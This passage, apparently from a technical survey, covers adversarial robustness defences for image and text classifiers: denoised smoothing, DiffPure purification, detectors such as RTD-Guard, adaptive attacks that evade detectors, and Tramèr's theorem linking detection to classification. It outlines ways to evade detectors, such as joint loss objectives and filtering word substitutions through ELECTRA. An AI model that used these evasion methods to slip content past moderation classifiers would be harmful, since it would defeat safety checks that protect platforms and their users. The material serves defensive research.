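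The method is weaker at large radii. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed 0.80, so Carlini and colleagues had to raise σ to 0.5 and then to 1.0 to certify larger radii. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 82.8% to 77.1% and then to 60.0%. At radius 3, they certified 13.1% of pictures, while the best existing classifier trained specially for smoothing reached 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when a picture is very noisy, the denoiser has so little information that it fills in features of the wrong category.

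They report that denoising and classifying take 1.5 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, in batches of 32. If each noisy copy takes that long, certifying one picture with 10,000 copies takes about four hours. If a whole batch takes 1.5 seconds, it takes about eight minutes. On the small pictures in CIFAR-10, the same type of GPU processed 825 copies a second, so a certificate from 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

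### Later attempts to improve the certificates

An ImageNet denoiser is trained on the kind of picture it will clean, but many defenders have no such data. Choi and colleagues used part of a text-to-image generator trained on general pictures. They chose the component that enlarges small pictures because it tends to preserve what is already there. Some popular generators do not suit this method because they work on a compressed code rather than the pixels that carry the noise.

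With an unmodified ResNet-50, this data-free denoiser certified 47.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, two points below the ImageNet diffusion model. Tuning the denoiser and the classifier on generated images raised the figure to 50.4%, but a customer cannot tune the vendor's classifier. Choi and colleagues left commercial black-box services to future work.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why the classifier still struggles with cleaned pictures. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the picture:

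cleaned picture = original + σ × (actual noise − estimated noise)

The noise terms in this formula have a standard deviation of 1, so σ multiplies the error. The classifier then receives pictures unlike those it learned from, a mismatch known as covariate shift. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that makes the mismatch especially harmful and trained the classifier on the results. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% with the unmodified classifier, 68% after training on randomly chosen noise and 74% with their method. Only the 62% applies to a defender who cannot retrain the classifier. They tested only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by nearly ten points.

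Raising σ allows larger certificates but makes the answers less accurate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tries to avoid this tradeoff by having a second model choose σ for each picture. The choice must not change when an attacker alters the picture slightly, so the method smooths and certifies the second model too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii.

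On ImageNet, choosing σ for each picture helped less than the headline gains suggest. With an unmodified classifier, choosing between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 certified 54.6% at radius 0.5, while using σ = 0.5 for every picture certified 64.4%. The fixed setting also certified more at radii 1.0 and 1.5. It fell behind only at 2.0, where it could certify nothing and the adaptive one certified 15.6%. Sun and colleagues beat an earlier method that adapts σ, but only after fine-tuning the classifier. Even then, the fixed setting with the unmodified classifier certified more up to radius 1.5.

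*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to denoising in many steps. Its model starts from pure noise and moves each estimate towards the input, with a fixed limit on the total information it takes from the input. That limit allows the same formula for the radius to be used. On 250 ImageNet pictures with σ = 2.0, the best version gave 32.0% a correct label and a certificate of some size, compared with 26.8% for the single-step method. At σ = 1.0, the single-step method did slightly better, with 62.0% to 60.4%. Extra steps therefore help mainly when the noise is so strong that most pictures fail with either method.

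| Denoiser and classifier, ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Classifier left unchanged | Classifier also tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues: purpose-built denoiser, ResNet-50 | 31–33% | Not tried |
| Choi and colleagues: data-free denoiser, ResNet-50 | 47.0% | 50.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues: diffusion model, large modern classifier | 71.1% | Not tried on ImageNet |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues: diffusion model, medium-sized modern classifier | 62% | 74% |
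| Sun and colleagues: σ chosen for each picture, large modern classifier | 54.6% | 60.6% |

None of these later papers reports more than 71.1% at this radius with an unmodified classifier. Progress since 2022 has come mostly from tuning the classifier, which the defender of a fixed model cannot do.

### Purification without a certificate

A defender can also clean each input once and classify the result without a vote, which is called purification. DiffPure, a well-known version from 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to mask the attacker's changes, then runs a diffusion model through many steps to rebuild the picture. The classifier receives one query per picture instead of a thousand. Without the vote there is no certificate, so the case for purification depends on how well it withstands attacks.

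DiffPure's first tests, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, gave a robust accuracy of 71.29%. That would have matched good adversarial training with no retraining at all. It did not last:

| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original report, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Stronger attack, 2023 | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.83% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 44.53% |

The defence had not changed between these tests. A proper attack needs the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, but storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a GPU has, so the early tests approximated the gradient. The noise also makes the gradient differ from run to run, so a single run is a poor guide. *ADBM* (2024) solved both problems by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them and by averaging over many random runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness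 in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another full-gradient estimate for diffusion purification, of about 46.84%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, also found that when the attack succeeds, the cleaned picture still shows the right object. But traces of the attacker's change survive, and an ordinary classifier is sensitive enough to be misled by them. DiffPure held up better at ℓ2 0.5, where Chen and colleagues lowered its robust accuracy only from 80.60% to 75.59%.

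A smaller experiment shows that a weak attack can make a purifier look much more robust than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) first describes attacking a diffusion purifier with gradients from a simpler stand-in network. This left accuracy at 69%, about where random noise would have left it. A second attack, which took two days on two GPUs, started from 64 correctly classified pictures and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or 9 pictures. Part of that fall is due to chance, because the purifier's randomness sometimes makes the classifier mislabel pictures it usually gets right. An uploader who can try repeatedly can exploit those mistakes too. If an altered picture gets through one time in ten, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

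Testing has since improved but is still difficult. The tests of *NADD* (2026), a newer purification method, average each gradient over 20 random runs but use approximate gradients where full ones are impractical to compute. Purifiers are particularly vulnerable to attackers who have exact gradients, so *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) introduces a way to compute them with less memory.

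Purification is still useful. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 0.0% at this budget, so about 45% is a large gain for a defender who cannot change the classifier's weights. The attacker in these tests also had full gradients through both models. The platform's uploaders don't have gradients for the vendor's model, though they could download the denoiser if the platform used a public one.

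### Costs that remain

Denoising needs computing power as well as queries. If the platform made 1,000 noisy copies of each upload and its denoiser ran at the speed Carlini and colleagues report for ImageNet, it would need about 540 data-centre GPUs on the faster reading of their figure and about 17,400 on the slower. These estimates include time spent running their classifier, which the vendor would do here. Delay could matter more than cost for a car or a face-recognition gate, which has to respond within a fraction of a second.

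Smoothing also makes ordinary mistakes more common. Carlini and colleagues' classifier fell from 88.6% correct to 82.8% at the lowest noise level. A loss of 5.8 points would give the platform 58,000 more wrong or missing answers a day, or 580 for each attack. That is fewer than the 85,200 from an average hardened ImageNet model. The loss is larger with a simpler denoiser and an older classifier. Salman and colleagues' black-box system labelled only 56% of unaltered pictures correctly at the setting that worked best for radius 0.5.

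The guarantee covers a narrow set of changes. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, changing every colour value by one step out of 255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.52. Nobody could see that change, yet it is more than twice 0.62, the largest radius that 1,000 queries can certify at σ = 0.25. That radius does cover changing 1,000 of the picture's 150,528 values by about 5 steps each. Other noise distributions give certificates in other distances, but the denoiser then has to learn to remove that noise instead. None of these certificates covers cropping or masking.

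The denoiser also has to suit the pictures. Choi and colleagues tested their data-free system with CLIP as the classifier. On eight datasets of fairly ordinary subjects, such as food, pets and cars, it certified an average of 44.5% of pictures at radius 0.5. It certified only 11.0% of satellite photographs, 5.8% of skin lesions and 4.3% of diseased crops. The denoiser explains only part of this drop, because CLIP was already weak on these three subjects, with accuracy between 21% and 43% without added noise. A hospital or a mapping company would probably have to train a denoiser on its own pictures, which requires no labels if the training objective is mean squared error.

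## Detecting and rejecting suspicious inputs

A detection-only defence leaves the classifier unchanged and either passes on its answer or rejects the input. Suppose an uploader alters a violent picture so that the vendor's classifier labels it harmless. A denoiser has to clean the picture well enough for the classifier to label it violent, while a detector only has to detect the tampering and leave somebody else to decide what to do about it.

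Detecting attacks also differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs. A detector that rejects inputs unlike a moderation classifier's training data could block a harmless pencil drawing and accept an adversarial photo, because adversarial photos can look typical. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector that compares the network's internal activations for an input with its activations for training images of the same label. On CIFAR-10, the detector rated the adversarial version of a picture as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

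### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject inputs that score above a threshold. With a threshold that gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the platform in the running example would stop 95 of the day's 100 attacks. It would also reject 9,999 of its 999,900 harmless images, so only one in 106 rejected images would be an attack.

| FPR | Harmless images rejected a day | Attacks among the rejected images, at 95% TPR |
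|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,054 |
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Published tests can hide this problem because attacks usually make up a far larger share of their inputs than of real traffic. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which describes a detector for models that handle both images and text, sets its threshold for an FPR of 2% and tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. If a detector with that FPR had a TPR of 95%, about 98% of the images it rejected in such a test would be adversarial, compared with fewer than one in 200 on the platform.

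Many papers report only the AUC, the chance that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a TPR too low to be useful at an FPR of 1% or lower, where the platform would have to operate.

### What happens after a rejection

The platform must decide what to do with images the detector rejects. Blocking them all would wrongly block about 10,000 uploads a day, while publishing them anyway would make the detector useless. Human review is the obvious choice. At 30 seconds an image, reviewing 10,094 images would take 84 hours a day, or about 11 people working eight-hour shifts.

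Fallbacks for rejected inputs differ between systems. A face-recognition gate can require a pass card. A car cannot reject a road sign and carry on as before, so it needs a cautious default, such as slowing down or relying on a map.

Attackers can exploit the fallback too. Someone who learns what triggers the detector could overwhelm the reviewers by uploading thousands of harmless pictures that set it off. Repeated attempts also help an attacker, as they do against purification. At a TPR of 95%, 14 independent attempts give an attacker a 51% chance of getting at least one picture through.

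### Detectors sorted by access

Which detectors a defender can use depends on what the defender can read. Zhu and colleagues sort earlier text detectors partly on this basis, and the same division works for images.

| What the detector reads | Example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | GradMask hides the words with the largest gradients and measures the change in confidence | A defender with white-box access |
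| Internal signals | RDE estimates how common a text's internal signals are among ordinary texts | A defender with white-box access |
| Scores | WDR deletes one word at a time and examines how the confidence changes | A customer who receives numerical scores |
| Labels | VoteTRANS swaps in synonyms and takes a vote on the resulting labels | Any customer |
| The input alone | A language model measures how improbable the text is | Anyone who sees the input first |

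*FeatureLens* (2025) checks images for attacks using only the input. It reduces each image to 51 numbers that describe its frequencies, gradients (changes in brightness across the image), edges and textures, then passes them to a small classifier trained to recognise attacks. The platform could run it without the vendor's help, but would need adversarial examples to train it.

*AdvScan* (2026) deals with licensed models on small devices, where buyers cannot inspect the model's internals and may get no help from its owner. It adds another source of information, the device's power use as it runs.

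The number of queries a detector makes can matter as much as the access it needs to the classifier. WDR queries the classifier once per word, so it makes about 161 queries for a film review of 161 words, the median length in a standard test set. VoteTRANS makes several queries per word. A customer who pays per query might find both too expensive.

Detectors that read a classifier's internal signals may also fail when the classifier is replaced, because the new version produces different signals. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved detectors from one network to another and tested them against attacks that used knowledge of both the detector and the classifier. The unadjusted detector's AUC was 29.9%, which is worse than guessing. A detector trained from scratch for the new network scored 84.0%, and one that reused parts of the old detector scored 87.7%. However, the reused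 detector has to run the old classifier on every input, even after the defender has replaced it.

### RTD-Guard, a detector with two queries

RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, targets attacks that replace words with near-synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. It requires numerical scores but no gradients, internal signals or examples of attacks.

The detector uses ELECTRA, a public language model whose training resembles this task. During that training, one network replaces some of the words in a sentence with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to spot the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network as it is and works in four steps:

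1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word or part of a word, the probability that somebody replaced it.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious pieces.
3. It sends the original text and the masked text to the classifier, and compares the confidence in the label that the original received.
4. It squares the difference and rejects the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

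In one example, a classifier labels a news item about an email scam as science and technology with 97% confidence. An attacker changes "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier then labels the item as world news with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard hides the suspicious pieces, the classifier's confidence in science and technology is 96%, which leaves at most 4% for world news. Confidence in world news therefore falls by at least 0.50, whose square is 0.25, so RTD-Guard rejects the item.

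Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard against four attack methods on news items, film reviews and restaurant reviews. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the attacks, and equalled or beat every other detector in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384.1 seconds for WDR, another detector.

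ELECTRA did better than GradMask on most tests, even though GradMask has access to the classifier's gradients. Zhu and colleagues explain that gradients identify the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. In an attacked text these may be the attacker's substitutes, but in a harmless review they are often words such as "wonderful", and hiding them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. ELECTRA instead picks out words that don't fit, which in harmless text tend to be names and rare terms that matter less to the label.

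The results support RTD-Guard as a filter against existing attack programs. But at an FPR of 10%, a service that handled a million texts a day would reject nearly 100,000 harmless ones, and Zhu and colleagues do not report the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The attacks were also designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker could download ELECTRA for free, run every candidate word through it, and keep only those it scores as natural. An attacker could also alter so many words that the attack still works when RTD-Guard hides five pieces. One of the four attack methods checks grammar and fluency, and RTD-Guard caught at least 96.3% of its attacks, but that method does not use ELECTRA. RTD-Guard also needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the text.

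### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten image detectors that researchers had proposed over the previous year and that had looked similarly promising. They considered three attackers: one who does not know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but not its trained weights. All ten detectors failed against the attacker with full knowledge, although two made attacks noticeably harder on simple images.

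Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector made of a second neural network. They combined it with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has ten scores, one for each category. The combined function has an eleventh score that is the highest whenever the detector would reject the picture. They then ran an ordinary attack on this function, aiming for one of the first ten labels. A picture that gets such a label both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

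One detector that read the classifier's internal layers caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version obtained in training caught 81% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector then evaded detection completely. This raised the average change to the input from 0.169 to 0.227 in ℓ2 distance, still less than half the usual limit of 0.5.

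The most resistant of the ten detectors classified each picture repeatedly with random parts of the classifier switched off, and rejected pictures whose answers varied. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. It also looked fairly strong against Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, catching 60% of the pictures, but they found that the attack was optimizing a badly scaled quantity. When they searched for pictures that fooled many random versions of the classifier at once, 98% got through. The average change on CIFAR-10 grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but was still invisible.

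Keeping the weights secret did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner used separate data to train a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier with a built-in detector, then attacked the copy. The altered images fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Their attacker had as much training data as the defender, but the platform's uploaders probably have less.

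Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers attack their own detectors with full knowledge and report at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

### Recent detectors under adaptive attack

Some recent tests still fall short of that advice. *FeatureLens* uses three standard attacks that aim only to fool the classifier, along with a ready-made set of adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD examples, tests it on four other attacks, and reports that it still works well. This is evidence that the detector has learned more than the quirks of PGD, but none of the four attacks is designed to evade it. The study therefore adds a separate test with an attack aimed at the detector.

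*USAD* (2026), which compares the statistics of a group of inputs with those of ordinary ones, uses a common form of adaptive attack. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for changes δ within the budget that

maximize [ the classifier's loss on x + δ − the detector's suspicion of x + δ ]

The first term rewards a wrong label and the second penalizes detection. An attacker with white-box access to both models can follow the gradient of the whole expression.

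*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests five detectors against such attacks. Four use standard measures, such as the classifier's highest probability or the distance between its internal signals and typical ones. The fifth is a new detector called a verifier, a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then undergoes adversarial training while the classifier stays fixed. If the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label, the system rejects the image. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector accepted, with thresholds set for an FPR of about 5%.

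| Detector and attack budget | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, ℓ2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Trained detector on internal signals, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Distance from typical internal signals, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Energy (a summary of all the scores), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
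| Highest probability, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

The standard detectors do no better here than in 2017. The verifier is an improvement, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 21.5% of the ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The platform would then reject about 465 harmless images for each attack it stopped, compared with 105 if the verifier caught 95% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The ℓ2 budget in the second row is six times the usual one, so that test is especially severe.

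Nearly all of the verifier's advantage comes from its adversarial training. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed it in a CIFAR-10 test, the share of attacks that got through rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The training teaches the verifier to label attacked images correctly, so the best detector in the table is itself a hardened classifier. To build it this way, a defender needs the original classifier's gradients and suitable training data. The platform has neither, though the owner of a car's vision system may have both.

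### Turning a detector into a classifier

The strongest detector contains a robust classifier, which may not be a coincidence. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, one could use a robust detector to build a classifier that withstands changes half as large.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

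1. It gives x itself the correct label.
2. For every input within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust on x at distance ε/2 only if it correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

The classifier Tramèr builds first runs the detector system on the incoming input z, which an attacker may have altered. If the system returns a label, the new classifier returns the same one. If the system rejects z, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

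Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search cannot come up empty, since x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input w instead, but the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

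d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system accepts w, and w is within ε of x, so the label it gives w must be correct. The new classifier therefore classifies every z within ε/2 of x correctly. This holds for every input x on which the system is robust, so the new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's robust accuracy at ε.

Error-correcting codes use the same idea. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips cannot turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid message.

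The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that rejects an input z whenever some input within ε/2 of z gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to z and the detector accepts z. The midpoint of x and z is within ε/2 of both. It has the correct label because the classifier is robust around x, and it has the same label as z because the detector would otherwise have rejected z. The label of z is therefore correct.

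This second construction also rejects unaltered inputs that lie near a boundary between labels. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If that figure is exact, an ideal detector built from the model would withstand changes of 16/255 on 73.71% of images, but it would reject or mislabel the other 26.29% even if they were unaltered.

### Fourteen detectors and what their results implied

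Researchers know much more about how robust classifiers can be than about detectors, so Tramèr used the theorem to check published detection results. A detector system fails on an input if it rejects the harmless version, misses the attack or mislabels the original. Adding the rates of these failures gives a cautious estimate:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − FPR − share of attacks missed − ordinary error rate

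The published results for one 2019 CIFAR-10 detector implied robust accuracy of at least 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, anyone with enough computing time could turn such a detector into a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, half that distance. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 30% there. Either the detector represented an enormous, unreported advance in robust classification, or a better attack would defeat it.

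Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. One team used adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, and its detector missed at most 5% of them at a false positive rate of 20%. But 8.9 is more than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as an attack, so the team's attacks must have been weak.

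The verifier's results pass this check easily. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its false positive rate was 5.6%, it missed 57.2% of attacks, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 7.0%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves about 30%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, well below the 79% that Tramèr's best classifier had already reached. Passing the check does not prove that the verifier will withstand stronger attacks.

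Comparisons between certified systems are more reliable, because no later attack can lower their figures. The best certified detector that Tramèr cites handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and the best certified classifier handled 39% at 4/255. At double those distances, the figures were 32% and 33%. Tramèr cautions that the theorem means less here, because anyone with unlimited time could certify more images by checking every possible change. Still, the figures are close, as expected if detectors can withstand changes only twice as large as classifiers can.

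### How far the argument reaches

The main weakness of the argument is the size of the search. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine possible settings, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ pictures, so nobody could run such a classifier with a guarantee of success. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists. Theorists have constructed artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible but takes an impractical amount of computing, and the theorem does not show that detection is hard for those tasks.

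Tramèr replies that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' example of random noise. The theorem needs no extra data, so it extends such limits to detectors. In that example, the minimum number of training examples grows with ε², so a detector at ε needs at least about a quarter as many as a classifier at the same distance. Tramèr's reply is persuasive but is not a proof, since someone may yet find a way to gain robustness from extra computation on each input.

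The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ do, but the usual measure of a sticker or patch does not. Two small patches in opposite corners of a picture are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both must cover the whole picture. The theorem therefore doesn't cover patch detection, nor does it cover the platform's cropped and masked uploads unless someone finds a suitable distance for them. Detection might be much easier than correction for such changes, but this would have to be tested.

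The number of replaced words is a true distance between texts, so the theorem applies to attacks that replace words. On one set of attacks on news items, RTD-Guard missed 2.5% at a false positive rate of 10%, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 7.5%. If no attack did better, the system would have 80% robust accuracy with detection. The theorem would then imply that a slow classifier could reach 80% robust accuracy without detection when an attacker may replace half as many words. A buyer could compare that figure with the robust accuracy of the best text classifiers before trusting the detector.

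The theorem concerns the worst change within the budget, which a real attacker may never find. Many of the platform's uploaders may copy a public attack program, and a detector that fails against an expert could still stop most of them. The detector's value then depends on how quickly they learn to evade it. Detectors that compare each query with earlier ones try to catch them while they are learning.

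A defender can also depart from the theorem's setting by waiting for a group of inputs before answering any of them. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets a model learn from the unlabelled inputs it has to classify, including the altered ones, and also lets it reject inputs. The paper proves that this combination can need far fewer training examples than rejection alone, although the procedure may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier the paper cites. The top model on RobustBench now does about as well without rejecting anything or waiting for a group.

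Results about groups of inputs do not always limit false alarms. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) counts a defence as successful if it flags adversarial groups at a different rate from natural ones, but sets no limit on how often it flags the natural ones. A platform with 9,999 harmless images for every attack could not use this guarantee without a separate limit on the defence's false positive rate.

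The main remaining reason to hope that detection is easier than classification is that a detector can handle perturbations twice as large at the same robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. An ideal detector built from it would therefore have a robust accuracy of 85% at 4/255, six points more than the classifier. That gain is small given that the detector would also reject or mislabel 15% of unaltered images.

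A defender can often install a detector without permission to replace the classifier. For example, a hospital supplier might train a robust verifier but be unable to use its labels until a regulator approves them. The supplier may more easily get approval to use the verifier only for sending doubtful scans to a radiologist, though it would still need to collect the data and pay for the adversarial training.

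## Detectors that carry a guarantee

A detector that has passed every test may still fail against the next attack. Certified detection replaces the tests with a proof. The most important proof for security shows that the detector rejects every successful attack within the perturbation budget, meaning every allowed change that alters the label the classifier gives a picture. The opposite form guarantees that the detector never rejects a harmless input.

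A detector can guarantee that it misses no attacks by rejecting every input, or that it raises no false alarms by accepting every input. A guarantee about attacks is therefore useful only alongside a measured false-positive rate (FPR). Zhang and colleagues report both, for a defender who can read the classifier's weights but cannot change them.

### Turning a certificate into a detector

Suppose a classifier gives a clean picture x the label A, and an attacker changes it into a picture x̂ that gets the label B. Write q for the margin. On x, A beats B by at least q(x), and on x̂, B beats A by at least q(x̂), so the attack has moved the gap between the two scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂). A change of size ε can move that gap by at most √2·L·ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant from the margin certificate. Therefore

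q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

The defender sees only one picture and does not know whether it has a clean original. But q(x) cannot be negative, so every successful attack has a margin of at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects all inputs with margins up to that limit catches every successful attack. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the limit is about 0.42. A picture that scores 3.0 for "harmless" and 2.7 for "violent" has a margin of 0.3, so the detector rejects it. It accepts a picture with a margin of 0.5, because no successful attack of size 0.3 could have produced that margin.

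The detector rejects any picture whose margin is below √2·L·ε, because the margin certificate then gives a radius below ε. Any sound certificate can serve as a detector in this way. An attacked picture is always within ε of its original, which the classifier labels differently, so no sound method could certify the attacked picture at ε.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. At ε = 0.3 it rejected every attack and 31.5% of harmless pictures. The FPR was 10.5% at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. (Their discussion credits this detector with 35–41% at ε = 0.5, but their results table gives those figures for two other detectors, which estimate L.)

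The 31.5% FPR may be too low. Zhang and colleagues' baseline rejected every picture whose certified radius, computed by SortNet's own method, was below ε. By the reasoning above, that should be the same rule, yet its FPR was 59.0%. The constant √2 may explain part of the difference. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet, describes it as a generalization of networks built on ℓ∞ distances. If SortNet guarantees only that no single score moves by more than the size of the change to the picture, the gap between two scores can move by 2ε, and the limit should be 0.6 instead of 0.42. Judging by the FPRs at neighbouring budgets, that would raise 31.5% to nearly 50%. The rest of the difference is unexplained, so 59.0% is the safer figure to plan with.

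The rule needs only the scores and a valid bound on L, so a customer could apply it to a vendor's classifier if the vendor supplied the bound. But it would be useless for an ordinary deep network. When the scores are probabilities, no margin exceeds 1, so at ε = 0.3 the detector rejects every input if the bound on L is above about 2.4, and the bounds for ordinary deep networks are far higher.

### Estimating the constant from nearby pictures

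For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate made afresh for each input. The defender attacks the incoming picture z with up to ten gradient steps, staying within ε of it and stopping if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q(z′) be the margin of z's label there, which is negative if another label has overtaken it. The estimate is

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε)

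The simpler of their two detectors, here called the search detector, rejects z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε. Substituting the estimate turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition reduces to

q(z′) ≤ 0

The search detector's rule no longer contains the Lipschitz constant. The detector rejects a picture exactly when the defender's own small attack changes its label. If the attack lowers a margin of 2.0 to 0.5, the detector accepts the picture, but if it lowers the margin to −0.3, the label changes and the detector rejects it.

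The second detector also takes ten steps in the opposite direction, towards a nearby point where the classifier is more confident, which Zhang and colleagues call the local centroid. Attacked pictures tend to lie further from their centroids than clean ones do, so the centroid detector uses that distance along with the margins. Given the same search result, it rejects everything the search detector rejects, plus some pictures whose labels nearly changed.

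The table gives the centroid detector's FPR. It rejected at least 99% of successful attacks in every case.

| Classifier | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| The same design after adversarial training | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 9.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on ImageNet | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% |

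The ViT-B/16 result at ε = 0.1 compares well with that of A²D, an earlier detector that measures how much change it takes to flip a label. A²D caught 89.5% of the attacks at an FPR of 11.2%.

The platform in the running example could not run either detector, because both need gradients from the vendor's model. If the vendor ran the centroid detector and its FPR on uploads were 3.6%, the detector would reject about 36,000 harmless pictures a day, or 360 for each attack. At 30 seconds a picture, reviewing them would take 300 hours a day, or about 38 people on eight-hour shifts.

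All that work would protect only against very small changes. In a 224 × 224 colour picture, an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change about 650 of the 150,528 colour values by one step out of 255. Few attacks succeed within that budget, even with no detector. The strongest attack Zhang and colleagues tried fooled their ImageNet classifier on 14.1% of pictures.

The search detector raises false alarms because it cannot distinguish an attacked picture from a harmless one that somebody could attack. Both have a different label nearby. Its FPR is therefore the share of harmless pictures on which a ten-step attack succeeds, which is nearly all of them on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5. A detector could do better if it also used information about what natural pictures look like, but many of the detectors that adaptive attacks have broken relied on such information.

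### A condition the defender cannot check

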